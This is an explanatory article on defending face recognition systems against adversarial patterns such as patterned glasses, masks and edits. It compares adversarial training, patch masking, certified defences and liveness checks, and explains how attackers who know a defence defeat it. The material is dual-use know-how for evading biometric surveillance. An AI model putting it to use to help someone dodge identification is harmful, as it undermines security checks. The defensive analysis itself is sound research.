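The owner of a recognition system can retrain the recogniser, cover suspicious patterns before recognition, or check that the camera sees a live, undisguised face. All three have worked in some experiments, but several defences failed when the attacker knew about them or used a pattern of a different shape.

### Training on altered faces

Adversarial training shows a recogniser attacked pictures together with the right names. It looks for weights θ that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has done their worst:

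min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a photograph, *y* is the right name, and δ is the attacker's change, which must stay within a set limit. The training program holds the weights fixed while it computes the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photograph, and repeats.

The limit on δ determines what the recogniser learns to resist. Researchers often let the attacker change every pixel slightly, say by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether training with this limit protects a recogniser against the patterned glasses from 2016. They used a recogniser that named ten celebrities and digitally pasted the glasses onto photographs. Even the most resistant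 version named fewer than 40% of faces correctly under a strong attack. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was below 70%, compared with 99% for the original recogniser.

The training did work against the changes it was meant for. When an attacker changed every pixel by up to 8 levels, one recogniser trained this way still scored 69%, while the original scored 0%. But a pixel on the glasses can go from black to white, a change about 32 times the training limit, so the recogniser's training included nothing like them.

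Wu and colleagues therefore trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture. For each photograph, the program slides a grey rectangle around to find where it does the most harm, then computes a pattern to fill it. This training protected much better against the glasses, although they aren't rectangular. The table shows the percentage of faces named correctly when the researchers pasted on a square patch instead of the glasses.

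| Share of picture covered | No defence | Trained on small changes | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 94.2 | 99.3 |
| 5% | 80.7 | 48.3 | 98.7 |
| 10% | 41.2 | 34.4 | 97.8 |
| 15% | 19.4 | 28.9 | 97.2 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 23.5 | 81.2 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

Rectangle training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures here, and it protected against patches up to twice the size of the training rectangles. Most of the protection was gone when patches covered 25% of the picture. Training on small changes made the recogniser more vulnerable to the smallest patches.

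Telling ten people apart is a very easy test, and *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the recogniser had trained on all of them. Tong and colleagues later applied rectangle training to five recognisers that could each identify 100 people. Face masks with computed patterns still fooled four of them more than 70% of the time. On the fifth, FaceNet, the training cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24%, but it helped much less against glasses and stickers.

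The newest results come from September 2026. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, trained recognisers that compare strangers instead of naming a fixed set of people. The attacks were edits made with an image generator, such as slight changes in age, pose or lighting. Computing a strong edit takes 30 steps, which would make training too slow, so they trained on weaker edits that take three. For one recogniser, the training loss was

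*L* = 0.35 × *L*(ordinary) + 0.45 × *L*(edited) + 0.20 × *L*(edited, with faint pixel changes)

where each part is a triplet loss. The first part keeps the recogniser accurate on ordinary pictures. The table shows the percentage of true pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild that this recogniser still matched.

| Strength of edit | No defence | Trained on rectangles | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
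| 1 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 84.3 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 35.4 | 50.7 |

StyleAT helped at every strength without lowering ordinary accuracy, while rectangle training made the recogniser slightly worse against the stronger edits. On a second collection, StyleAT raised the share of matches at strength 3 only from 34.6% to 35.3%. People found the faces much harder to match at strength 3, so it is an extreme test. The experiment used 372 pairs of pictures. It tested only digital edits, so it doesn't show how well the training would work against real make-up.

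*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) reports that adversarial training, another defense, has often made ArcFace and CosFace less accurate on ordinary pictures, because it distorts their embeddings.

### Finding the patch and covering it

A system can also remove the pattern before the image reaches the recogniser. *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a second network, trained to mark which pixels belong to a patch, then blanks out those pixels and passes the rest of the face to the recogniser.

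The recogniser has to cope with the missing area, so the researchers trained it on faces with random, irregular parts blanked out. This raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89% to 94%. With patterned glasses covered, it named 91% of faces correctly, compared with 64% without this training.

An attacker can compute a pattern that fools both the face recognition network and the network that finds patches. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added a step that divides the picture into 64 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. If the patch-finding network marks more than 14 of the 196 pixels in a square, the system blanks the whole square. To keep a square that lies entirely within the patch from being blanked, the attacker has to make that network miss about 93% of its pixels.

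The table shows the percentage of faces named correctly, from a set of 100 people.

| Attack | Covering marked pixels | Covering whole squares |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Glasses, attacker unaware of the defence | 91.4 | 84.7 |
| Glasses, attacker aware of the defence | 16.5 | 82.9 |
| Face mask, attacker unaware of the defence | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Face mask, attacker aware of the defence | 4.6 | 81.8 |

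Without any defence, the glasses and the mask each reduced accuracy to 0%. Covering only the marked pixels keeps accuracy a few points higher than covering whole squares if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. If the attacker does know, covering whole squares works better, because its accuracy drops very little further.

In the same tests, a recogniser with rectangle training correctly identified only 3% of faces with patterned glasses and 80% of ordinary faces. Rectangle training did far worse here than in Wu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because telling 100 people apart is harder than telling ten apart.

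Covering also worked, though less reliably, when the system had to match people it hadn't seen before. With a threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000, a small ArcFace network matched 98% of ordinary pairs, 73% of pairs with patterned glasses and 67% with patterned masks. A larger network with a different loss matched 96% with glasses and 91% with masks. The attackers in this test didn't know about the defence.

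When the system masks a patch, it removes the computed pattern, but a dodger still benefits from having part of their face hidden. Paint or make-up spread over the whole face is harder to counter, because the system can't mask the whole face.

Filters that smooth or clean up the whole picture don't need to find the patch. Wei and colleagues note that noise-removal software may neutralise a patch by treating it as noise. But how well such filters work depends heavily on the kind of attack. Shapira and colleagues tested a diffusion model that adds noise to a picture and then reconstructs it. The model raised the share of matches by up to 37 percentage points against one kind of edit, but lowered it by up to 6 points against another.

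### Guarantees against a patch of a given size

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer for a particular picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one for software that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. It covers parts of the picture with blank rectangles large enough to hide any patch of the expected size.

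Suppose the software names one of ten people, and Anna wears a small patch that makes it answer "Ben". The defence works like this:

1. Cover each part of the picture in turn and record the answers. Most say "Ben", but the one that hides the patch says "Anna".
2. If all the answers agree, accept them. Here they don't, so take the picture that gave the minority answer, "Anna", and add a second rectangle in every position.
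3. If the answer stays "Anna" every time, accept it. If it changes, discard it.
4. If no minority answer survives, accept the majority answer.

Step 3 rejects any wrong minority answer as long as the software recognises Anna whenever the patch is hidden, because one of the second rectangles covers the patch and changes the answer to "Anna". To certify a picture, the researchers therefore check that the software gives the right answer with every pair of rectangles on the unattacked picture. If it does, the guarantee holds for any pattern in any position, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

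On ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 classes, the defended software classified 83.9% of unpatched pictures correctly. For 62.1% of pictures, the researchers could guarantee the right answer against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described this as the best certified defence against patches for software that gives each picture one label.

The glasses from 2016 covered 6.5% of the picture, more than three times as much. A blank rectangle big enough to hide them would also hide the eyes and eyebrows. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on faces, it correctly identified 63% of faces with computed stickers but only 5% of those with glasses.

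The method also depends on answers that are either identical or different. The system can answer "Anna" for two pictures, but their embeddings will differ slightly whenever a rectangle moves. It could compare "match" and "no match" instead, but covering the eyes can turn a true match into a non-match even without an attack. The researchers' check of the guarantee also doesn't cover people who join the gallery later.

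Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, proved a different kind of guarantee for comparing strangers. It requires a network whose output never changes by more than its input:

|*F*(*x* + δ) − *F*(*x*)| ≤ |δ|

Here *F*(*x*) is the embedding before the system scales it to length 1, and |δ| is the total size of the change to the picture. Moving the tip of an arrow of length *R* by a distance *d* turns the arrow by at most the angle whose sine is *d*/*R*. Emma's embedding has to turn 27 degrees before she stops matching her stored photograph, so she can't dodge recognition with a change smaller than *R* × sin 27°, or about 0.45*R*.

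This limit is hard to make large enough for worn patterns. Glasses that cover 6.5% of a 112-by-112-pixel picture and change every colour value there by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, make a total change of about 25. Emma's embedding would need a length of about 54 to rule them out. Paik and colleagues found that applying an existing training method to typical recognisers guarantees protection only against very small changes. They propose another method that raises the limit, but its guarantee covers faint changes to the whole picture, not patches.

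### Checking for a live face

Presentation attack detection looks for signs of a fake rather than identifying the person. It may check for paper texture or the fine pattern of a screen, check that the person blinks, or ask them to turn their head. This can expose someone holding up a photograph, but it is less useful against a worn pattern because the wearer blinks and moves like anyone else.

Depth sensors have a similar limitation. They measure the distance to many points on the face, so they can distinguish a head from a flat print, but patterned glasses or a forehead sticker hardly change the head's shape. Infrared cameras might be more useful against printed patterns, since some inks that look dark in ordinary light nearly disappear in infrared. A recogniser using the infrared image would then receive a different pattern from the one the attacker computed. Face paint might fade too,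 depending on its ingredients.

In *Ghost Attack* (October 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka reported fooling face recognisers, presentation attack detectors and morphing attack detectors with a 19th-century stage illusion. A reflection of one person's face appears over another's, so the camera records a mixture of the two. Morphing attack detectors look for pictures that blend two people's faces.

The three presentation attack detectors accepted 80% to 96% of the attacked video frames as live. With a fairly strict setting, the four morphing attack detectors missed 16% to 61% of them. The five recognisers matched 0.04% to 13.7% of frames to the wrong person, at a threshold meant to allow false matches in 1% of comparisons. A frame has to pass all three checks to defeat a system that uses them, so the overall success rate can't exceed the lowest of the three rates.

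ArcFace made the most wrong matches, but nearly all were to a third person whose face wasn't in the mixture. It never matched the person in the reflection at that threshold, so the intended impersonation failed. Another recogniser did match that person in 7.3% of frames. MagFace resisted almost every attack, but it also failed to match 14.8% of unattacked pictures to the right person.

The result for presentation attack detection is weaker than it seems because the supposedly live faces were photographs on a laptop screen, which a good detector should reject. The three detectors accepted 90% to 95% of these photographs even without the reflection, and two accepted fewer once it was added. The study therefore doesn't show that the illusion would hide a real person from a detector that can recognise a screen. It also didn't test depth sensors.

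### Gates and crowds

At a gate, the system can refuse to open if anything looks wrong, without knowing who the attacker is. Someone wearing patterned glasses can take them off and try again, and staff can deal with anyone who won't. The owner can also limit the number of attempts, since each one gives the attacker another chance. If a disguise has a 30% chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent, three attempts give the attacker a 66% chance of getting in.

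Detecting a disguise doesn't reveal who is wearing it. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about software that detects edited pictures. Even a perfect detector wouldn't identify the person in the picture, and many people edit their photographs for harmless reasons.

False alarms are also a bigger problem in a crowd. Suppose 100 people in a million wear computed patterns, and a detector flags 95% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 95 wearers and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be right. A recogniser that can work with partly covered faces and has several frames of each person is more useful against dodging than a detector.

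People may notice an attack that the software misses. Wei and colleagues point out that a pattern may be impractical, however well it fools a recogniser, if it attracts attention or suspicion or is illegal to wear. A guard at a gate is likely to question someone with a bold grey rectangle on their forehead. The same rectangle might not stand out at a protest where many people have painted faces. Natural-looking make-up is harder for people to spot in either place.

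A system that films people from further away can also use body shape and gait, the way someone walks. Wei and colleagues describe hiding the face as only one part of hiding a person. Glasses and make-up don't change body shape or gait, so the system might still link two sightings of someone whose face it can't match. To identify that person by name, it would also need a stored record of their body shape or gait.

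### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can seem strong because the test used an attack computed for an undefended system. Shapira and colleagues tested StyleAT on one recogniser, using the strongest version of an edit that StyleAT hadn't trained on. Without the defence, the recogniser matched 38% of the edited pictures. With it, the recogniser matched 89% when the attacker computed the edits on the undefended version, but only 50% when the attacker used the defended one. The defence's benefit therefore fell from 51 percentage points to 12.

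A fair test also has to let the attacker work around steps that block the attack's calculations. RADAP's network scores each pixel, and the system turns each score into a yes or no. A tiny change to the picture usually leaves that answer the same, so the attacker can't calculate which changes help. Liu and colleagues let the attacker replace this step with a smooth curve, which lowered accuracy from 91% to 16%. They don't mention a similar replacement for the step that blanks whole squares, so a better attack on the complete defence may exist.

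Keeping a recognition system secret may not protect it, because partial knowledge can be enough for an attack. Tong and colleagues tested computed stickers on a version of FaceNet that identified 100 people. The stickers succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training photographs, and 92% when the attacker knew only the network's design. Many recognisers use published designs, so an attacker may be able to guess the design.

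Keeping a system's details secret also protects it less when it compares strangers. Patterned glasses designed without knowledge of the target system succeeded 13% of the time against a FaceNet that named 100 people and 54% of the time against one that compared strangers. The two tests used different photographs and training data, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about defences tested only on a fixed set of people.

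Dodging and impersonation also need separate tests. When Liu and colleagues used a smoothing filter as the defence, the recogniser correctly identified 68% of people wearing glasses designed for impersonation, but only 47% of those wearing glasses designed for dodging. Testing impersonation alone would have overstated how well the filter worked.

Wu and colleagues argue that digital attacks test a defence harder than worn ones, because a digital attacker doesn't have to cope with printing or changing angles. This makes sense for a recogniser trained to ignore patterns, but it is less certain for a network that detects patches, because one trained on sharp digital patterns might miss a printed pattern blurred by the camera.
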